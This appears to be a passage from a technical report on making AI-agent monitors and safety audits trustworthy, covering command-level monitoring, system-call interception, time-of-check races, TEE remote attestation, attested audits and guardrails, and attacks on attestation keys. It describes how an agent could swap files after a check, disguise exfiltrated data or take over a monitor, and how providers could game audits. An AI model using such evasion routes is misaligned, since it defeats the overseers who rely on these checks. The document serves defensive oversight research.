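Suppose the monitor receives every command before bot runs it, and the next command is "run report.py". The script might print a sales table, or it might upload f1, which nobody has approved. The monitor receives the same event in both cases.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the exact condition for avoiding this problem. Let τ and τ′ be two histories that could occur, let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from τ, and let *b*(τ) be the right answer. A monitor that is always right can exist if and only if, for all such histories,

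obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

The two histories of report.py violate this condition. Any monitor that receives only the command must allow it in both cases or block it in both, whatever has been proved about the monitor's code.

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent a tool described as checking proposed code changes. The tool did check them, but it also deleted a system file. The tool call and its output looked normal, and two existing defences that examined only the agent's prompt and tool calls did not block the call. A third defence, which monitored what happened on the computer, detected the deletion only after the file was gone.

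AgentBouncer instead intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. The deletion arrived as a separate request, which AgentBouncer refused, and the agent still finished its task. Across 340 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 99.4% without a defence to 10.6% with AgentBouncer. A language model decides on any request that the fixed rules and earlier decisions don't cover, so AgentBouncer can intercept an action and still reach the wrong verdict.

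System calls are easier to judge than tool calls, partly because they have documented effects. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that tools come with descriptions in ordinary language and don't have to declare their side effects. An agent that reads "clean up old records" may call a deletion tool with a pattern that matches far more records than anyone intended.

Even the full details of an action don't always reveal what it will lead to. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a web page tells an agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code (saves a version of the project). Many legitimate projects use such scripts. KAIROS writes the script to a separate copy of the folder and lets the agent continue. At the next commit, the script tries to send a secret key to an outsider, so the monitor blocks the request and discards the script.

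The company could use the same method to hold an email until Mia has looked at it. But the bot would continue as though it had sent the email, and later steps might depend on a reply. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

### When something changes after the check

An event can describe an action exactly and still be out of date by the time the action happens. For example, the improved file rule requires the hash of the contents to match the approval. At 400 seconds, the monitor hashes f1, finds that it matches what Mia approved, and allows the send. Before the mail program opens the file, bot replaces the contents with the customer list. The mail program then sends the customer list, even though the monitor's verdict was correct for the contents it checked.

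Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Son excludes concurrent races of this kind from the threat model of *Governed MCP*. The company can prevent this race by having the mail program copy f1 into memory that bot can't reach, hash the copy, and send that same copy.

Delays cause a similar problem. Mia's approval at 100 seconds is valid until 700. If the monitor allows a send at 699 and the email waits in a queue until 760, it leaves after the approval has expired. Reusing old decisions can also let an email out too late. AgentBouncer saves time by remembering its decisions for the rest of a run, and Joos and Pradel say they assume each decision stays valid for that long. That assumption fails under the file rule, because permission to send f1 at 400 would still apply at 800, after the approval has expired.

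Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a permission that covers one exact action, works once, and has to pass another check at the moment of use. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at the same time, and only one succeeded. Such a permission would help enforce the companion rule that no two sends may use the same approval number, since two simultaneous sends might otherwise both pass the check before the monitor recorded either. The paper is a preprint from a security company, and it says the method doesn't establish complete mediation.

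Ferrando combines these requirements in a short proof that a monitor can prevent violations. It has four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the monitor knows exactly which effects have already occurred.
3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

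The proof uses induction on the completed effects. At the start there are none, so nothing has broken the rule. A blocked action adds no effect. If the system releases an action, conditions 3 and 4 ensure that the rule still holds afterwards. VeriMon's theorem supports only condition 3, and only if the events are accurate. The company has to establish the other three conditions for the system around the monitor.

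### Tools, operating system or network

The best place for a monitor depends on the information that a rule needs. If bot runs report.py and the script uploads f1, monitors in different places receive different things:

| Position | What it receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | The command "run report.py", and perhaps bot's task and stated reason | What the script does, and any action outside the tools |
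| Operating system | The script opening f1 and connecting to a numerical network address | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| Network proxy (a program that relays traffic) | The web address and the uploaded data, if it can decrypt them | Changes to local files, and which file the data came from |

At the operating-system level, installing a software package and leaking a document can both appear as a connection to some address. AgentBouncer therefore blocks outgoing connections unless they go through its proxy, which decrypts web requests. For some other traffic, its language model still receives only the destination. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to combine decrypted network traffic with system calls, so people can compare an agent's apparent intentions with its actions. Hempel and colleagues prefer a proxy because eBPF methods for reading encrypted traffic depend on which encryption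 software is in use.

A proxy that receives every byte may still fail to recognise a file. KAIROS searches outgoing requests for known sensitive text, and Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could defeat this by disguising the text. The company would do better to block any outgoing data whose hash doesn't match an approval. A disguised copy of f1 would then fail the check because nobody approved that version. But bot could no longer fill in an ordinary web form without asking Mia.

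The file rule also needs information from two places, because Mia approves files in one system and they leave through another. Ferrando used scripted actions to test a similar arrangement, in which approvals took place in a local workflow and incident reports left through an MCP tool. Two monitors, one for approvals and one for the contents and destination of reports, blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When the approval monitor received only the MCP events, it had no record of any approval, so the system blocked the safe reports too. When it received all the events but without the incident numbers, an approval for one incident counted for another and an unsafe report got through.

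For the file rule, the company should therefore check each send where the data leaves, and take Approve events directly from the approval system, never from bot's claim that Mia agreed. It can then test the boundary by having a harmless script on bot's machine try to upload a marked file. The upload should fail, and the attempt should appear in the trace.

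## Showing that the verified program is the one running

If the test upload fails, some program on the company's network is blocking unapproved files, but it might not be VeriMon with the current file rule. An administrator could have installed last month's build, or one altered to ignore every tenth send, and either would probably pass the test. Logging in to the server wouldn't prove which build is running, because anyone able to replace the monitor could also change what the server reports about it.

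With remote attestation, the hardware produces the report instead. The monitor runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or server that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can report which program it loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine. A cloud provider can still stop the virtual machine, but can't read its memory or change it undetected.

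### How remote attestation works

Suppose a regulator wants to check a monitor in one of these virtual machines:

1. The host computer loads the virtual machine's starting contents in 4 KB pages. They include the firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small file system that contains the monitor.
2. A security processor on the same chip hashes each page as it loads. After page *i*, the running hash is *D*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*D*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *H*(page<sub>*i*</sub>) ‖ *m*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> gives the page's address, type and permissions. The final value is the measurement.
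3. The regulator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The monitor puts the nonce in a 64-byte field when it asks the security processor for a report.
4. The security processor writes the measurement, the 64-byte field and its firmware version into the report, then signs it. The signing key depends on secrets built into the chip and on the firmware version.
5. The regulator checks the signature through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. The regulator should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one.
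6. The regulator checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off. It then compares the measurement with the hash it expects.

Each hash includes the previous one, as in the hash chains used for logs, so changing one byte or swapping two pages changes the measurement. If every check succeeds and nobody has stolen a signing key, the regulator knows that a genuine AMD processor started this exact virtual machine.

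The nonce is easy to leave out. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features, such as message summaries, inside TEEs so that its owner, Meta, can't read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the original design put no timestamp or random value from the user's phone into the report. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Trail of Bits' audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rates this flaw high severity. Meta fixed it before launch by adding a random value from each connection.

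A nonce alone doesn't stop the company from running the genuine monitor on one machine to answer the regulator while a different program on another machine handles the files. To prevent this, the monitor can create a key pair and put a hash of the public key in the 64-byte field along with the nonce. Anyone who connects using that key knows the connection ends inside the measured virtual machine.

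The company can also use this key to make the monitor's privileges depend on the attestation result. It would keep the password for the outgoing mail server on a separate machine, which checks the monitor's report and, if it passes, sends the password encrypted with the monitor's public key. An altered monitor would have the wrong measurement, so it would never receive the password and couldn't send mail. Without some arrangement like this, a failed attestation has no effect until a person notices it.

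### From the proof to the expected hash

If the regulator gets the expected hash from the company, a match shows only that the company is running the program whose hash it supplied. The regulator still needs to establish that this is the program the proof covers.

The regulator can do this by repeating the build. It rechecks VeriMon's proof in Isabelle, generates the OCaml code, compiles it, and assembles the virtual machine with the same firmware, kernel and start-up options. A public tool then calculates what the measurement should be. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Asad and colleagues list three things that can prevent this: a compiler whose output varies between runs, a library without a fixed version, and a timestamp inside a binary. The regulator can't assume that a mismatch comes from a harmless timestamp,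 because a different timestamp and a malicious change would both produce an unrelated hash.

WhatsApp's Private Processing shows why reproducible builds matter. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), a user's phone compares the measurement with a third party's record. This makes it harder for Meta to give one user a specially altered version. But Trail of Bits found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the virtual machine images, which hindered independent review. A researcher who had read the source code therefore couldn't confirm that a published image was built from it, even though a phone could confirm that it had connected to that image. Meta has since made progress, but Trail of Bits still describes full reproducibility as a challenge.

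A simpler option is to accept any image signed with the vendor's key. AMD's processors support this and can abort the launch of a virtual machine if its measurement doesn't match a value its owner signed in advance. Updates become easier because the regulator doesn't have to rebuild each version. But the regulator must trust the vendor not to sign an altered monitor, which is much of the trust that attestation was supposed to remove.

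Reproducible builds also don't detect compiler bugs, because everyone who repeats the build gets the same faulty program and the same hash. The compiler checks described earlier are still necessary.

Attestation also does not use the proof. If the company deployed a monitor that never reports a violation, all six steps would still succeed as long as the regulator expected that monitor's hash. Asad and colleagues make the same point about a virtual machine with a hidden back door, which also has a valid measurement. The regulator learns which program started but needs a separate reason to trust it, in this case VeriMon's theorem.

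### Components loaded after the measurement

The measurement covers only what the virtual machine contains when it starts. If the monitor then reads its formula from an ordinary disk, somebody could change the formula's time limit from 600 seconds to 86,400 without changing the measurement. The company could prevent this by putting the formula in the measured file system, or by putting a hash of the disk's contents in the measured part and having the kernel check each block against it when reading the disk.

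In a more serious case, the WhatsApp audit found that the system loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings for programs, after taking the measurement. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code when it starts. An insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server, and attestation would still have succeeded. In the company's monitor, the same method could replace the function that reads the clock without changing a byte of VeriMon. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and allows only a limited set of characters in the others.

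The audit also found that the measurement left out the ACPI tables, in which the host computer describes the available hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could use them to add a fake device with access to protected memory. In the company's case, that device could write false entries into the table of approvals. Meta wrote a new boot loader that verifies the ACPI tables.

Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, all rated low or informational. Trail of Bits regard the issues as mistakes in implementation and deployment, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expect the same mistakes in other deployments. They recommend testing what happens when components misbehave or receive malicious input, which would have caught many of the issues.

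Attacks on the running program don't change the measurement either. If an agent took control of the monitor through a flaw in the event parser, the next report would be identical apart from the nonce. The measured virtual machine also contains a Linux kernel, which VeriMon's proof doesn't cover.

### Old versions and old data

An outdated monitor can also pass attestation, because its measurement was once accepted. Suppose the company fixes a flaw that let an agent create a false approval by putting a line break in a file name. If the regulator still accepts the flawed version's measurement, an administrator can reinstall that version and pass every check. Whoever keeps the list of accepted measurements therefore has to remove old entries promptly, and any server that hasn't updated by then will fail attestation.

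The processor's firmware has the same problem. AMD lets the machine's operator set a minimum version, but the operator can return to any version above that minimum, so the regulator should set its own minimum. The regulator also has to check the version in the AMD-signed certificate for the chip's key. WhatsApp's software originally relied on the version number that the firmware reported, so an attacker with compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. Meta now checks the version in the certificate.

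Even when the monitor program is current, the operator can replace its saved state with an older copy, because the disk is outside the TEE. Encryption hides the contents but doesn't prevent the replacement. The restored monitor would have no record of the approval numbers used since that copy was made, so agents could use them again, breaking the companion rule that each number works only once. To prevent this, the monitor could record a hash of each saved state in a log with outside witnesses and refuse to restart from any state but the latest.

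### Attestable Audits

The results of a safety test raise a similar problem, since a company could publish a good score for one model and then offer its customers another. An outside auditor usually can't check, because the company won't hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The auditor may also want to keep the test questions secret so that the company can't train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both sides send their material, encrypted, to a TEE. The protocol has three stages:

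1. Preparation is optional. The TEE makes a smaller copy of the model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It publishes an attestation containing the hashes of the original and the copy.
2. In the audit, the model's provider and the auditor each verify the TEE before sending anything. The TEE runs the auditor's code on the model in a sandbox (an isolated area), which releases a single overall score. The TEE then publishes an attestation that links the hash of the model and the hash of the audit to the score.
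3. When somebody uses the model, another TEE fetches the earlier attestations from a public log. It loads the model and shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the attestations. Every reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

The description and the pseudocode disagree about the second stage. In the pseudocode, the TEE signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. If someone implemented this literally, a provider could attach a better score to the signed record. This is probably a slip, and including the score in the signed data would fix it. Schnabl and colleagues also leave preventing replays to whoever builds a real system.

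They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, quantised to 4 bits per weight, using AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The enclaves couldn't use a GPU, the kind of processor that normally runs language models.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
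|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, model at 16 bits | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Auditing 100,000 tokens costs $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary four-core machine and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary machine, as the paper's summary says, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The summary gives the GPU figure as 21.7, which is the ratio between the ordinary machine and the GPU. The enclave audit is still cheap at $5.80, but it takes about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU.

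### What protected GPUs cost now

Most of this extra cost came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with protected GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price, and later measurements are much lower.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same type of GPU. With requests arriving at a fixed rate, the unprotected GPU produced 17.7% more tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% more for a 30-billion-parameter one. At the same hourly price, each token would cost about a fifth more with protection. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. Secure Boot, which checks software at start-up, was off during these tests, so the set-up was not fully secure.

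*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss on a newer GPU, NVIDIA's B200, of 1% to 3% with carefully configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Much of the difference comes from how programs send work to the GPU. Protection encrypts the channel that carries these instructions, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. A test program that sent 181 small jobs per step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled the jobs into one.

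Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they didn't measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the virtual machine. Audits may also be among the uses with higher overhead, because Asad and Grunseid link some of the high losses to tasks with long inputs and short outputs, and a multiple-choice test is such a task.

Measuring an audit's inputs and outputs also takes time. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system on an H100 that attests evaluations, quantisation, fine-tuning (further training) and chat sessions. It adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. If this comes on top of the H100's own slowdown, the total running time is roughly 1.3 times that of an unprotected GPU.

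PAL\*M also handles datasets too large for the TEE's memory. It hashes each record as it reads it, because if it hashed the whole dataset once at the start, someone could alter the copy on disk before the program read it. It combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order, so the result can match the expected value even if the program reads the records in random order. The researchers modelled the attestation protocol in Tamarin, an automated tool for checking security protocols, and confirmed its guarantees under their threat model. This result covers the messages the parties exchange but doesn't cover the code that produces them.

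### Whether the audited model is the one in use

In Attestable Audits, a provider may have the quantised copy audited and then serve the full model. The signed link between them shows that a known program made the copy from the full model, but it doesn't show that they behave alike. On the knowledge test, the GPU's 16-bit model was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the enclave's 4-bit copy, partly because the copy more often gave answers in the wrong format. The two were close on toxic prompts, failing on 13 and 12 of 500 (2.6% and 2.4%). But a dishonest provider could train a model to behave well after quantisation and badly before it. If the full model fits on a protected GPU, the auditor can test it directly.

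A matching hash also verifies only what was hashed. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as its weights, and a model that passed an audit as a chatbot may behave differently when given access to email. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes letting outsiders verify the prompt template and scoring rules as well as the model. A company could hash an agent's instructions and list of tools in the same way, then require a new audit when either changes.

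A provider could run the audited model for customers who check and a cheaper one for everyone else. The third stage of Attestable Audits prevents this only for replies whose attestation somebody verifies. People won't do that by hand, so the customer's software should verify each reply's attestation and discard any reply that fails before the agent acts on it.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Some developers advertise that their agents use a guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. Users of an online agent normally can't confirm this. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to confirm it without requiring developers to reveal how their agents work.

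A public program containing the guardrail starts inside a TEE, which measures it. The program then loads the developer's private agent and passes all the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail. When a user wants evidence, the TEE signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can rebuild the public program, calculate its measurement and compare it with the one in the report.

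The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, again on AWS Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a byte of the signed report (100 trials) and the reply shown to the user (100 trials). Verification detected the tampering in every trial. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work as designed, but none involved an agent trying to get around the guardrail from inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands there might succeed, and suggest that developers load only prompts, not executable code, after the measurement.

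Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer with the TEE than without it. Producing the report added about 0.1 seconds. An enclave has to keep all its software in memory, so the server cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, though still only $0.192 an hour.

One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. Its recall on unsafe content was 0.54, so 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would pass with a valid attestation that the guardrail had checked them. Only 59% of the messages it labelled unsafe were actually unsafe. A dishonest developer could get harmful replies through more often than these averages suggest, because the guardrail is public and the developer can test replies against a private copy until one passes. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

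Evidence that the check ran is much more useful for the file rule than for Llama Guard, because VeriMon's theorem covers the file rule check's verdicts. No such theorem exists for Llama Guard, so a user who knows that it ran can still rely only on its measured accuracy.

In these experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The measured program sent each message to an outside service and acted on the label it got back. If the connection is suitably secured, the attestation can show that the request went to the genuine service, but not which model the service used to answer it. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, was also an outside service. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

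The chat version of the system had another gap, because agents created their own reports, which covered the reply but not the user's message. In the researchers' example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent answers "No". A dishonest developer could show that signed answer under a different question. The main design prevents this by including the question in the signed hash.

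The company's monitor also depends on an outside service, the approval system, for its Approve events. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted program can establish which source its data came from, but not that the data is correct. The regulator could therefore confirm that the monitor received Approve(mia, f1) from the company's approval system, but it would have to examine that system separately to find out whether Mia was the one who clicked.

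## What trusted hardware has to be trusted for

The regulator's evidence that the company is running VeriMon is a report signed by a processor. The report is good evidence only if the processor works as its manufacturer describes and nothing else can use its signing key. The sixth premise is that both conditions hold.

### What the guarantee assumes

Asad and colleagues list what a user of AMD's TEE still has to trust:

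- AMD put no back door in the chip, keeps its root keys secret and supplies authentic certificates.
- The processor and its firmware have no exploitable flaws. This includes the microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor, and the software of the security processor that signs the reports.
- The encryption, hashing and signature methods are sound.
- Whoever holds the running machine doesn't tamper with it physically.
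- The program inside the TEE has no exploitable flaws of its own.

In return, the user no longer has to trust the server's administrators, its other customers or the hypervisor that runs its virtual machines. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one".

The assumption about firmware has already failed more than once. AMD disclosed a flaw in how its processors checked microcode updates, which could have let a server's administrator break the protection of a virtual machine. In May 2026, it announced fixes for more flaws, some of them in the security processor (AMD, 2026). AMD's threat model includes attacks by administrators, so AMD fixes the flaws that allow them. A virtual machine's attestation report can show that the microcode fix is installed, so a regulator can require it.

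Other attacks are outside AMD's threat model. AMD doesn't promise that a virtual machine will keep running, although switching the monitor off does little harm if only the monitor has the mail password. AMD also doesn't promise to prevent side-channel attacks, such as those using the timing leaks that seL4's proof leaves out. Such attacks threaten the monitor's keys more than its verdicts.

Physical attacks matter more. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) describes what its TEEs protect against. On some processors, an optional mode stores a check code with each small block of memory so the processor can detect changes.

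| Attack on protected memory | By software | Physical, without check codes | Physical, with check codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Changing it | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Putting old contents back | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Encrypting the memory protects its contents from someone who sees the encrypted memory once, for example after stealing a memory module, but not from someone who can watch it while the program is running.

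Customers who buy a TEE to keep data secret care most about the first row. A monitor depends more on the other two, because its verdicts are reliable only if its table of approvals and its list of used approval numbers are correct. Intel doesn't claim to stop someone with physical access from restoring an old copy of either, even when check codes are used.

The check codes improve detection of deliberate changes, but they also make the server less reliable because they occupy space it would otherwise use to correct accidental memory errors.

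### Who can reach the machine

How well the vendors' threat model fits AI oversight depends on whom the overseers are worried about.

Suppose the company is honest and wants protection from its own agent. The agent might gain administrator rights on the server, but it can't open the server's case. Intel and AMD had this kind of attacker in mind, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) is a reasonable defence.

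The situation is different when a regulator is worried about the company. If the company rents its servers, the cloud provider has physical possession of them. AMD's threat model assumes that the provider might misuse its control of the hypervisor but will not tamper with the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second assumption is economically rational, because a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

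Their argument treats the provider as a disinterested third party, which isn't always true in AI. Google, for example, both develops models and runs a cloud. A provider may also own a stake in a developer whose models run on its servers. A regulator would then need another reason to believe the provider won't help the developer cheat.

If the company under audit owns its servers, it is also the party that AMD and Intel assume will not tamper with them. Its staff could work on a server for weeks in a locked room, so the regulator has most reason to fear tampering, the attack that the vendors exclude.

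An ordinary attestation report doesn't show which case applies. Rezabek and colleagues point out that the report certifies the processor and the program but contains no evidence of where the processor is. The company could therefore claim to rent a server from a well-known provider while running the monitor on its own premises.

### Lost keys and the vendors' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server can obtain attestation keys using equipment that costs under $1,000 (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

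Neither vendor changed its position that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD therefore plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to the company's earlier statement of this position, in which Intel declined to list two related attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because it had never claimed that its memory encryption would resist them. Intel also advised people who rely on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected.

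Asad and colleagues see results like these as confirming the decision to exclude physical attacks. That is a fair account of what the vendors promised. But before 2025, a regulator might have assumed that only a government or a specialised laboratory could carry out such an attack on a modern server. A cost of $1,000 would not deter any company that trains AI models.

Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) that an attacker using only software could extract the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an older vulnerability. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first part of the work as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware.

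This reply should reassure an honest operator who keeps the firmware up to date. It is less useful to a regulator, because the operator chooses the firmware and the regulator normally learns the version from the attestation report. An attacker who has the root secret can forge a report that gives any version. A cautious regulator would therefore refuse reports from that generation of processors unless it had independent evidence that the secret was safe.

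The vendors sometimes defend against attacks outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes fixes that AMD supplied for an attack that needs physical access, even though it considers the attack out of scope. AMD's current firmware also checks at start-up for one kind of tampering with the memory set-up and records the check in the attestation report.

### What each loss does to an audit

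The consequences depend on what the attacker obtains. The table compares the effects on the company's monitor and on a safety test that runs inside a TEE and publishes a signed score.

| Attacker's gain | Effect on the monitor | Effect on the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Can read protected memory | Can copy the mail password and send files without the monitor | Can learn the auditor's secret questions |
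| Can change protected memory | Can add approvals that Mia never gave | Can alter the score before the TEE signs it |
| Has one processor's signing key | Can sign a report that VeriMon is running when it isn't | Can sign a score for a test that nobody ran |
| Has one processor's root secret | Can do the same for any firmware version, so an update doesn't restore trust | The same |
| Has the manufacturer's root key | Can certify processors that don't exist | The same |

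Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's TEEs keep their signing key in main memory, so physical access can expose it. AMD's security processor holds its own signing key, so the immediate danger on AMD's TEEs is to the protected program's secrets. But the monitor's secrets include the private key that proves to the regulator that a connection ends inside the TEE. Anyone who copied this key could run a different program and answer in the monitor's place.

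A stolen signing key also works for other servers, because the regulator's certificate check establishes only that a genuine processor signed the report, not which one. The company could take the key from a single old server and use it to sign reports about monitors in all its data centres.

Checking the report more carefully wouldn't help. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, forged reports from a related attack passed Intel's own verification library. A nonce wouldn't help either, because someone with the key can sign a new report containing any number the regulator sends. If a separate machine releases the mail password to whatever passes attestation, it will release the password to the forger.

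NVIDIA's protected GPUs rely on a TEE in the server's main processor, so stolen keys would also let an attacker run AI workloads without protection, according to SecurityWeek. A company could then tamper with the model or the score in a safety test on such a GPU and still produce a valid attestation.

If outside witnesses recorded a signed score in March and somebody stole the signing key in June, the March score can still be good evidence, but only if the regulator knows when the theft took place. A company that has owned a server since it left the factory could have taken the key on the first day.

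Some guarantees hold even if the TEE fails. VeriMon's theorem is still true, but the regulator no longer knows whether VeriMon is running. The company still can't rewrite log entries without detection if outsiders hold a root that covers them, because that guarantee depends on the hash function. But it can fill the log with new entries from a false monitor.

### Proofs about TEEs

Formal verification can reduce how much of a TEE people have to take on trust, especially the firmware. In Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the hypervisor still allocates memory, but firmware checks its requests so that, for example, two protected virtual machines can't receive the same page. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li et al., 2022) uses Rocq to prove that an early version of this firmware protects a virtual machine's data from a malicious hypervisor. The proof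 takes the processor's behaviour as given, so a fault in the chip or an attack on the memory itself could still expose the data. It will also be some time before many companies can benefit, since Sakurai could find no production hardware with Arm's design in 2026 and had to test on an emulator.

VeriSMo (2024) does something similar for AMD. It is a small program, verified with Verus, that looks after secrets and measurements inside a protected virtual machine. The proof allows for the hypervisor interrupting the program at any point and changing parts of the machine's state. It assumes that AMD's processor and firmware follow their specification, but flaws that AMD announced in May 2026 put that assumption in doubt.

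Other proofs concern the messages exchanged during attestation. In *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification*, Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer (2021) modelled Intel's protocol in ProVerif, the tool used for the transparency logs described earlier. They found discrepancies in Intel's specification while writing the model. After resolving these, they used ProVerif to prove that an attacker who controls the network can't make a verifier accept a false report. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key and that the processor's keys are secret. TEE.fail violates the second assumption, so the theorem is still valid but doesn't rule out that attack.

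Formal analysis has also shown that attestation doesn't guarantee a user is connected to the intended machine. In the diversion attack, which Sakurai describes, two machines run identical protected programs and an attacker silently redirects a user's connection to the wrong one. Both machines pass attestation, so the user can't tell them apart. This does no harm if both are equally safe, but it matters if an attacker has physical access to one of them.

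None of these proofs shows that a signing key is still secret or that nobody has opened the server. Most remedies add another party whom the regulator has to trust.

### Proving that a machine is in a data centre

Rezabek and colleagues add the cloud provider. Their system relies on a second component, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what software a server has started and can sign reports about it. The provider issues certificates for the TPMs in its own data centres. If the company rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor, the system works as follows:

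1. When the server starts, the processor measures the host software and records the results in the TPM.
2. The TPM makes a certain signing key available only if those measurements are the expected ones.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its attestation report.
4. The regulator sends a nonce and receives two reports, one from the TEE and one signed with the TPM-protected key. It checks that the nonce, the key and the measurements they have in common all agree.

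A company might run the monitor in its own building and forward the TPM requests to a rented server. The comparison in the fourth step is designed to detect this, because the two reports would describe different machines.

Rezabek and colleagues prove this property mathematically. They define an ideal TEE with one extra command, which always returns a true statement of the TEE's location. They then prove that their protocol is as secure as the ideal TEE, meaning that any attack on the protocol would also work on the ideal TEE. The proof holds even if the attacker controls all the host's software and can intercept, replay or alter messages. It assumes that the processor and the TPM are genuine and correct, that nobody has tampered with the hardware in the data centre, and that nobody exploits a hardware flaw that was unknown when the system was set up.

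The regulator therefore also has to trust the provider's physical security, its certificates and the TPM. The TPM adds to the risk. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a flaw from 2026 that could let a privileged user of a machine falsify the keys a TPM uses to sign its reports. Rezabek and colleagues note that if the link to the TPM fails, the user still has the ordinary guarantees of a TEE, but those guarantees are not enough for a regulator whose main worry is physical access by the company.

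The evidence is weaker when the provider also runs the hypervisor and supplies a TPM in software, because the link then depends on the provider's honesty as well as on hardware. The prototype runs on Intel servers in Google's cloud. It wouldn't yet work on AMD servers, which measure a virtual machine at launch but have no equivalent way to record what it loads later.

### Endorsement by the owner

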